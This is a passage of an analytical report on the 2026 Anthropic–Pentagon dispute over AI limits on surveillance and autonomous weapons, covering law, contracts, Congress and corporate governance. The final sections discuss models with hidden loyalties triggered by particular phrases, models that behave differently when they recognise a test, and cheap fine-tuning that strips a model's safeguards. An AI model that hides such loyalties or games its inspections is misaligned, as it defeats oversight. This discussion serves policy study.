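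Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved away from Anthropic by September 10. He said military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He had an interest in saying so, and no published test supports him. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to features missing from the government platform, not to worse models. The Pentagon evidently thought the substitutes were good enough to complete the move.

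Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any supplier might fall behind. The Pentagon will lose less from the next refusal if it has several suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal may have made later ones less effective.

### Why Claude stayed in use for seven months

Substitutes for Claude were not ready in February. Two weeks before the exclusion, a senior official told Axios that cutting off Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The Pentagon had to remove Claude one system at a time, and any replacement needed security approval for classified work. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

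Claude helped identify targets in Iran, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that The Intercept cites. This did not necessarily cross either red line, because Anthropic objected to weapons that act without human involvement, not to software that helps people choose targets. But a company can do little to restrain uses it never learns about, and when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

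Anthropic's leverage was greatest during these months, when an immediate withdrawal would have left the military with much worse tools. Using that leverage would have meant cutting off troops in the middle of a war. The company gave it up by offering a transition instead, partly because it accepted that the military should not depend on its approval.

### The return for Mythos

The government re-engaged with Anthropic when the company had something harder to replace. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic briefed senior officials before releasing the model to outsiders and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together, in talks that the US District Court for the Northern District of California described as "productive and constructive."

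The court cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was still telling judges that Anthropic was a security risk. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by June, agencies were clamoring for the model while the White House gave no guidance on whether they could use it.

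Mythos shows that a technical lead can bring back a government that has publicly rejected a supplier. It is weaker evidence that such a lead can protect a company's ethical limits, because the government could use Mythos for cybersecurity without conceding anything on surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not lift its exclusion of Anthropic in return.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

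The contract itself was a small loss. It was worth at most $200 million, or $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its November securities filing, so the entire contract was worth little more than one day's revenue. When the Pentagon signed it in July 2025, Anthropic's revenue was about $1.4 billion a quarter, and the contract could have supplied nearly 2 percent of that.

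Anthropic feared that the retaliation would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the value of the contract.

The strong third quarter does not prove that this forecast was exaggerated, because Judge Lin had blocked most of the measures since March. Anthropic also gained some customers by refusing. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps on the weekend after the exclusion. But few companies could have counted on a surge of public support or a quick injunction. A start-up that earned most of its revenue from defense contractors might have gone out of business before a judge could rule.

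### Investors and public benefit status

Anthropic's size also makes it dependent on outside funding. According to the November filing, it has committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which it can do only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in it and supply much of its computing power. Both also work for the Pentagon, and Hegseth's order, read literally, would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that investors had raised concerns about the order.

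Anthropic has already changed its position on another ethical question because it needed capital. In a 2025 memo to staff that *WIRED* published, Amodei wrote that the company would seek investment from Gulf states even though this would probably enrich dictators. He argued that Anthropic needed the money to stay at the frontier and could take it without giving the investors control.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter, which is developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legally protects directors who turn down a profitable contract, but doesn't require them to turn one down. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance, and shareholders generally need at least 2 percent of the stock to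 do so. OpenAI's main operating company has had the same legal form since October 2025, and it accepted the clause that Anthropic refused.

Anthropic has a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. If a chief executive wanted to refuse a government demand and shareholders wanted him to give in, the trust could protect him. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its members' consent, so the protection is weakest when nearly all investors want to comply.

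### Friedman's objection

The economist Milton Friedman would have asked whether Amodei had the right to refuse. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), Friedman argued that an executive is an employee of the shareholders and should make as much money for them as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. He thought that an executive who gives up profits for a social aim in effect taxes the owners, customers or workers and decides how to spend the money, which is a job for elected governments.

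The main answer to Friedman is that shareholders care about more than money. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), point out that his argument works when shareholders can pursue a social aim as well as the company can. Instead of giving to charity, for example, a company could pay dividends and let its owners donate the money. The argument fails when the harm comes from the business itself. Shareholders who dislike mass surveillance cannot use their dividends to undo it, and it may be much cheaper for the company not to take part.

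This is a good answer on behalf of Anthropic's owners, who invested in a public benefit corporation that had published its restrictions. Friedman allowed that people might set up a corporation for purposes other than profit. His complaint about unelected executives making public policy is harder to dismiss, and Luckey's criticism of Anthropic resembles it. But declining a contract takes nothing from taxpayers and leaves elected officials free to buy elsewhere, so it is a much weaker form of private government than Friedman described.

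His theory also predicts when a refusal is likely to end. Executives can most easily keep principles that cost their shareholders little money or that attract customers and staff. Anthropic's red lines met that condition if only the contract is counted, but no one can know how long the company would have kept them if the courts had allowed the whole ban.

### Employees

AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, so their staff have more influence than most employees. In late February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to hold the same two limits as Anthropic. They warned that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that another would give in.

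OpenAI signed anyway, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned in March over the agreement, saying that the limits had deserved more deliberation. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed", as The Intercept noted. Employee anger may have contributed to the revised surveillance clause, but customers and the press were also critical at the time, so its effect is hard to isolate. Google's employees had no more success against their company's classified agreement.

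In the California case, 38 people who worked at major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, they argued that punishing the company would "chill" professional debate about the risks of AI. Some were supporting a competitor against their employers' customer. The brief helped Anthropic in court but did not stop any rival from replacing it.

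At Anthropic, by contrast, staff pressure probably made it easier to keep refusing. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and it recruits people who share them. If Amodei had dropped the red lines, some employees would presumably have left. That pressure could weaken as the company hires thousands of people who join for other reasons.

### A constitution that stops short of the military

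Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Abiri (2026) objects in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the military, where such a refusal might matter most.

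Anthropic says openly that its constitution covers "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some specialized models do not fully fit it. The company told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". It also said in the constitution that it would keep evaluating how specialized models could meet the same core objectives. This is more qualified than Abiri's statement, since a military model might still learn many of the same values. But Anthropic has not published the standards it uses instead, so outsiders cannot tell which of the constitution's standards it kept.

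The exception has a practical basis, since a model trained to object on grounds of conscience would give the D.C. Circuit more reason to fear a refusal during an operation. Anthropic made its military models more acceptable to the Pentagon by leaving its red lines mostly to the contract. The exception also weakens Özden's First Amendment argument, because Özden assumed that Anthropic's constitution applied to those models.

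All four companies that signed Pentagon agreements in 2025 promised to help refine models for areas including "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on their later red lines. Anthropic did not comment on its contract. But Amodei had publicly offered to help the Pentagon make autonomous weapons more reliable, so working on such systems was consistent with refusing to let Claude run them before they were ready.

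### The power to rewrite the rules

A company that writes its own rules can also change them. Abiri writes that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient", citing OpenAI, which announced personalized advertising in January 2026 after Altman had called advertising a last resort. OpenAI also dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in early 2024, and Google removed its pledge on weapons a year later.

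Anthropic loosened its best-known safety commitment on February 24, 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Since 2023, the company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if it could not show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. TIME reported that the new version dropped this promise. Instead, the company would publish more about risks, try to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and consider delaying development if it led the field and the danger of catastrophe was significant.

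Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". On this reasoning, less careful companies would build the same models if Anthropic stopped. The change concerned training, not military use, and no public evidence links it to the Pentagon's ultimatum, although the timing invited suspicion.

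Kaplan's reasoning applies almost as well to the red lines, since the Pentagon could get a model from OpenAI if Anthropic refused. Anthropic kept them anyway two days later. One difference is that the company could have lost its whole position in the industry by pausing development, while the military contract was worth about a day's revenue. Also, Amodei said he could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms, which is a reason to refuse even if someone else will do the work. Abiri gives him credit for that, but thinks that whether AI identifies bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

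## Public law and built-in limits as alternatives to company policy

Anthropic's leaders could drop the red lines at any time, and the red lines never applied to other suppliers. An act of Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. But current law allows much of what Anthropic refused to permit.

### Autonomous weapons under current rules

No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy that dates from 2012. Its latest published text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive's strictest rules cover weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate.

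The directive does not require a human operator in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version had no such requirement, and the 2023 version kept the same looser standard. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defense official who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but that may only describe how the military behaves.

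The directive relies mainly on senior review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds the research and engineering post. The same officials must approve the weapon again before the military fields it, except that the under secretary for acquisition takes Michael's place. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including human-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks by missiles or drones. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

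The directive leaves out cyber weapons, and it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. Officials also tend to apply it to the drone or missile and not to the software that picks the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this software should itself count as a weapon, because it increasingly makes the decision to strike. Claude's reported role in Iran, helping people identify targets, fell below the directive's threshold for autonomy.

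On June 5, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to warn against a hurried revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

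An "any lawful use" clause would therefore let the Pentagon use a model to run a fully autonomous weapon. The weapon would have to comply with the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and prohibits disproportionate harm to civilians. The Pentagon would also be expected to follow its own directive, but Hegseth can rewrite it, and a supplier would struggle to show that breaking an internal policy made a use unlawful.

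### Buying data about Americans

The Fourth Amendment usually requires a warrant for a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need one to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Federal law also restricts phone and internet companies from giving customers' records directly to the government. But it doesn't stop data brokers, who collect similar information from phone apps and advertisers, from selling it to anyone, including the government.

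The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data, including data from Americans' phones. It did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it had purchased. It said its staff had received permission to search the American data only five times in two and a half years. The NSA later acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet connections, though not the contents of their messages. The Pentagon's intelligence rules treat information that anyone can buy as "publicly available", which makes it easier to collect.

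The government still faces some limits on collecting information about Americans. Intelligence staff need an authorized mission to do so. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions for authorized law enforcement. Intercepting Americans' calls or messages usually requires a court order.

A shortage of staff has also limited surveillance. CEPA gives the example of an NSA linguist fluent in every Arabic dialect, whom the agency would have to save for its most important targets. If an AI system could do the same work on every intercept, the agency would no longer have to choose between targets. Similarly, five searches in two and a half years may reflect both restraint and the amount of work each search took.

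Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon could buy location, browsing and purchase records and have a model combine them into profiles of very large numbers of Americans, provided its lawyers could connect the work to an authorized mission. It would still need the usual legal authority to use the model to read their private messages. Trump's June memorandum prohibited "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but this does not change what the Pentagon could do under the clause, because the dispute is over lawful surveillance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service.

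In April 2024, the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for much of the data that agencies now buy without one. The Senate never voted on it. The bill would have protected mainly people in the United States and Americans abroad. As Rosen observes, neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's ruled out mass surveillance of foreigners.

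### What Congress did in 2026

Members of Congress, most of them Democrats, introduced several bills on military AI after the dispute. The main vehicle became the annual defense authorization act, which sets Pentagon policy and has passed every year for more than six decades. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced one bill on June 8, and the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of it into the draft act that the committee finished two days later. The draft also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force.

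The committee's draft would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Autonomous weapons would have to:

- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or shut them down
- have fail-safes that allow manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts

The draft would require the Pentagon to record failures and near misses and report incidents to Congress. It would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of June 2 proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the draft does not include one.

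These rules are much more detailed than Anthropic's red line on weapons, but also more permissive. The committee accepted lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a court would still have to interpret. The operational testing office would have more work just as the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

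The draft would forbid using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, according to NOTUS. But its surveillance protections are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals, and a ban on tracking protected groups might not cover a general search of commercial data. Congress would therefore settle more of the argument over weapons than over surveillance, where existing law is weaker.

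None of this was law by December 8, and the Senate committee's limits will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the act the president signs. The House passed its version on July 22 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), and both chambers released new texts on December 8. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes narrower AI measures, such as a pilot program for protecting the data in AI systems and autonomy requirements for crewless ships. The two chambers had still not resolved all their differences, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

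### Contracting rules

The executive branch moved faster, and mostly restricted suppliers. Hegseth had already ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. In June, Trump told national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, even if they are only subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policy to become standard contract requirements.

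A ban on remote shutdowns is sensible, and Anthropic had no power to carry them out anyway. The memorandum's words "prevent use of" could also cover a model trained to refuse a task, so officials could invoke it against built-in limits as well as contractual ones.

### Models the government builds or owns

Trump's memorandum also allows agencies to develop AI themselves where commercial products are unsuitable, and orders a plan for secure government computing facilities. If the government had its own model, it would have no company terms to dispute, much as it had no private owners of plutonium to deal with after Congress made the material government property in 1946.

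Building a frontier model would be extremely expensive. Anthropic's future spending commitments alone equal nearly four-fifths of the $1.14 trillion that the defense bill would authorize for a year. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes with Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States is a customer of a technology it "cannot replicate". Adapting an open-weight model, as Grogan suggested, would be cheaper.

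CSIS proposes a cheaper arrangement for the software that coordinates drones and assigns targets. Private companies would build it, but the military would own it, because something so important can't belong to a company "any more than the nuclear arsenal could". Ownership would protect the military from a chief executive's decisions.

A government-built model would remove the company's limits. Without the kind of oversight that Congress set up for atomic energy, nothing would replace those limits to protect the public from the military.

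### The case for legislation

In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that choosing the more ethical company does not address the real problem. Apart from the government's threats, they see the dispute as ordinary bargaining, in which the Pentagon may ask for products without ethical limits and companies may decline to sell them. Since the best models perform about equally well, another company will supply the Pentagon, and a reputation for principle may earn Anthropic more than the contract did. They conclude that Congress should restrict AI surveillance or autonomous warfare if the public objects to them, and strengthen procurement law if the public objects to how the government treated Anthropic.

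They wrote this four days after the exclusion and underestimated how hard Claude would be to replace, since the switch took seven months. But they were right that substitutes would come, and a statute is the only one of these limits that the Pentagon can't avoid by switching to a substitute. A useful change to procurement law would be to add a sentence to FASCSA stating that a disclosed restriction is not manipulation. The Pentagon could still buy elsewhere, but it could not label a supplier a security risk because of its terms.

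One objection is that Congress may not act. Senators let the 2024 data bill die, and ten months after Hegseth's ultimatum no new limit had become law. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants partly operational by October 2027. A new command of this kind needs Congress's authorization, but the command's planners wrote that, without legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

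Congress may also legislate badly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI will be out of date within six months, and a statute is harder to correct than a directive. Congress could also write "any lawful use" into law, or authorize the data purchases it now tolerates. Either would be worse for Anthropic's side, but opponents could at least see who voted for it and try to vote them out.

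Horowitz raises a different doubt, that parts of the administration may not feel bound by the rules Congress sets. A statute still gives everyone below the president more reason to comply than an internal policy does, because officials who break it may have to explain themselves to a judge rather than just risk a reprimand. However, the threat of court works only if the government needs those officials.

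### Obedient AI and the need for cooperation

A leader who tries to rule illegally needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and if enough of them refuse, he fails. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove that need. If AI systems could do these jobs and would obey whoever controlled them, a small group could seize power without anyone else's cooperation.

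The need for cooperation makes illegal rule harder, but not impossible. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners ordered an assault on the Russian parliament building. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to carry it out, and the coup collapsed within three days. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese army replaced him and sent in soldiers who opened fire.

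Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- An insider at an AI company could train a model to serve him secretly, and the model might pass this loyalty on to later models that it helps to build.
- A few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

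A company's usage policy does little against the second and third dangers, because the plotters may run the company. Davidson and colleagues want rules against helping with coups to apply to both governments and developers. They also want outside checks for hidden loyalties, and they want several institutions to share advanced models.

The argument depends on AI replacing people on a large scale, which has not happened in any army. CSIS estimates that operating a single small attack drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, and found that no country had fielded a drone that could complete a whole mission without human help. But armies are trying hard to reduce the number of people needed, for ordinary military reasons. AI is probably closer to replacing people in surveillance, which consists mostly of reading and sorting that current models already do.

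### AI that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law, much as soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders. They call agents that obey their users even when this means breaking the law "AI henchmen." They consider law-following especially important for agents that do government work, and they think the law could impose duties on AI systems without giving them rights.

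An agent that refuses an illegal order prevents the act. The alternative, punishing the person who gave the order, comes later and may not happen at all. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents immunity from prosecution for many official acts, and a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes.

The proposal answers much of Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives", because the limits would come from public law and Congress could change them. But a law-following model would not enforce Anthropic's red lines. It would assemble profiles from purchased data and run an autonomous weapon wherever the law allowed. In effect, it would hold the Pentagon to "any lawful use", which officials say is all they want. They might still object to a machine deciding what is lawful, and the D.C. Circuit's fear of models "shutting down unexpectedly" would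 also apply.

### A disputed order

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency has bought phone location records for a large American city. An official tells an AI model to reconstruct every resident's movements over the past year to look for foreign spies. The agency's lawyers say it doesn't need a warrant for data it has bought, a question the Supreme Court has never decided.

A model held to the soldier's standard would comply, because the order is not clearly illegal. The residents would then depend on a later lawsuit, which they could bring only if they found out. A model that refused whenever it had doubts would protect them better, but it would also block much lawful work, and whoever had trained its legal judgment would hold something like the veto that Michael accused Anthropic of seeking. A model that accepted the agency's legal opinion would give no protection against an official who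 chose agreeable lawyers.

The best rule is probably for the model to pause and send the question to someone outside the agency, such as a surveillance court judge. A decision about a year's worth of location records can be delayed another day, but a missile defense system has to act immediately, so any limits on it would have to be narrow and agreed in advance. Congress would need to create the procedure, because a company can't give a court new powers by training a model to ask for a ruling.

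To recognize an illegal order, a model needs to know the facts as well as the law. If the official asked for a list of people who had attended a protest, the Privacy Act would give the model a much clearer reason to refuse. But the official could instead ask for every phone that was in a certain square at noon, without mentioning the protest. A human analyst might remember what had happened there that day, or hear about it from a colleague. A model that sees one query at a time, on a classified network, may not know about the protest.

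A model's refusal also differs from a soldier's in scale. When one soldier misjudges an order, others may judge it correctly, but every copy of a model is likely to make the same mistake, whether it wrongly refuses or wrongly obeys.

### Writing and inspecting the limit

Limits written by Anthropic or OpenAI would face the same complaint about unaccountable companies, and the Pentagon would be setting its own limits if it wrote them. Congress has the best claim to write them, but a statute can't specify how a model should respond to every request, so somebody would have to translate general rules into training and tests. Nguyen raises the same question about surveillance and answers that Congress should set the limits, rather than the laboratory, the executive or the courts.

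It is harder to decide who should inspect the models. The Biden administration assigned voluntary testing of frontier models to a civilian standards agency. Under Trump's memorandum, the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence are to develop testing methods for national security AI. They are well placed to check whether a model is reliable, but they answer to the president, so they are poor judges of whether it would refuse an illegal order from him. Congress could give its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, access to the models, though the auditors would need security clearances and technical staff.

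Inspectors could test a built-in limit by giving the model thousands of illegal orders and counting how many it refused. This would show whether the limit worked in ordinary cases, but it could easily miss a hidden loyalty that appears only in response to a particular phrase. The model might also behave differently if it recognized the test.

A government that held a model's files could also weaken or remove a built-in legal limit after the inspection. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from one of OpenAI's commercial models by training it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Inspectors would therefore have to check the copy that the military was running, and check it again after every change.
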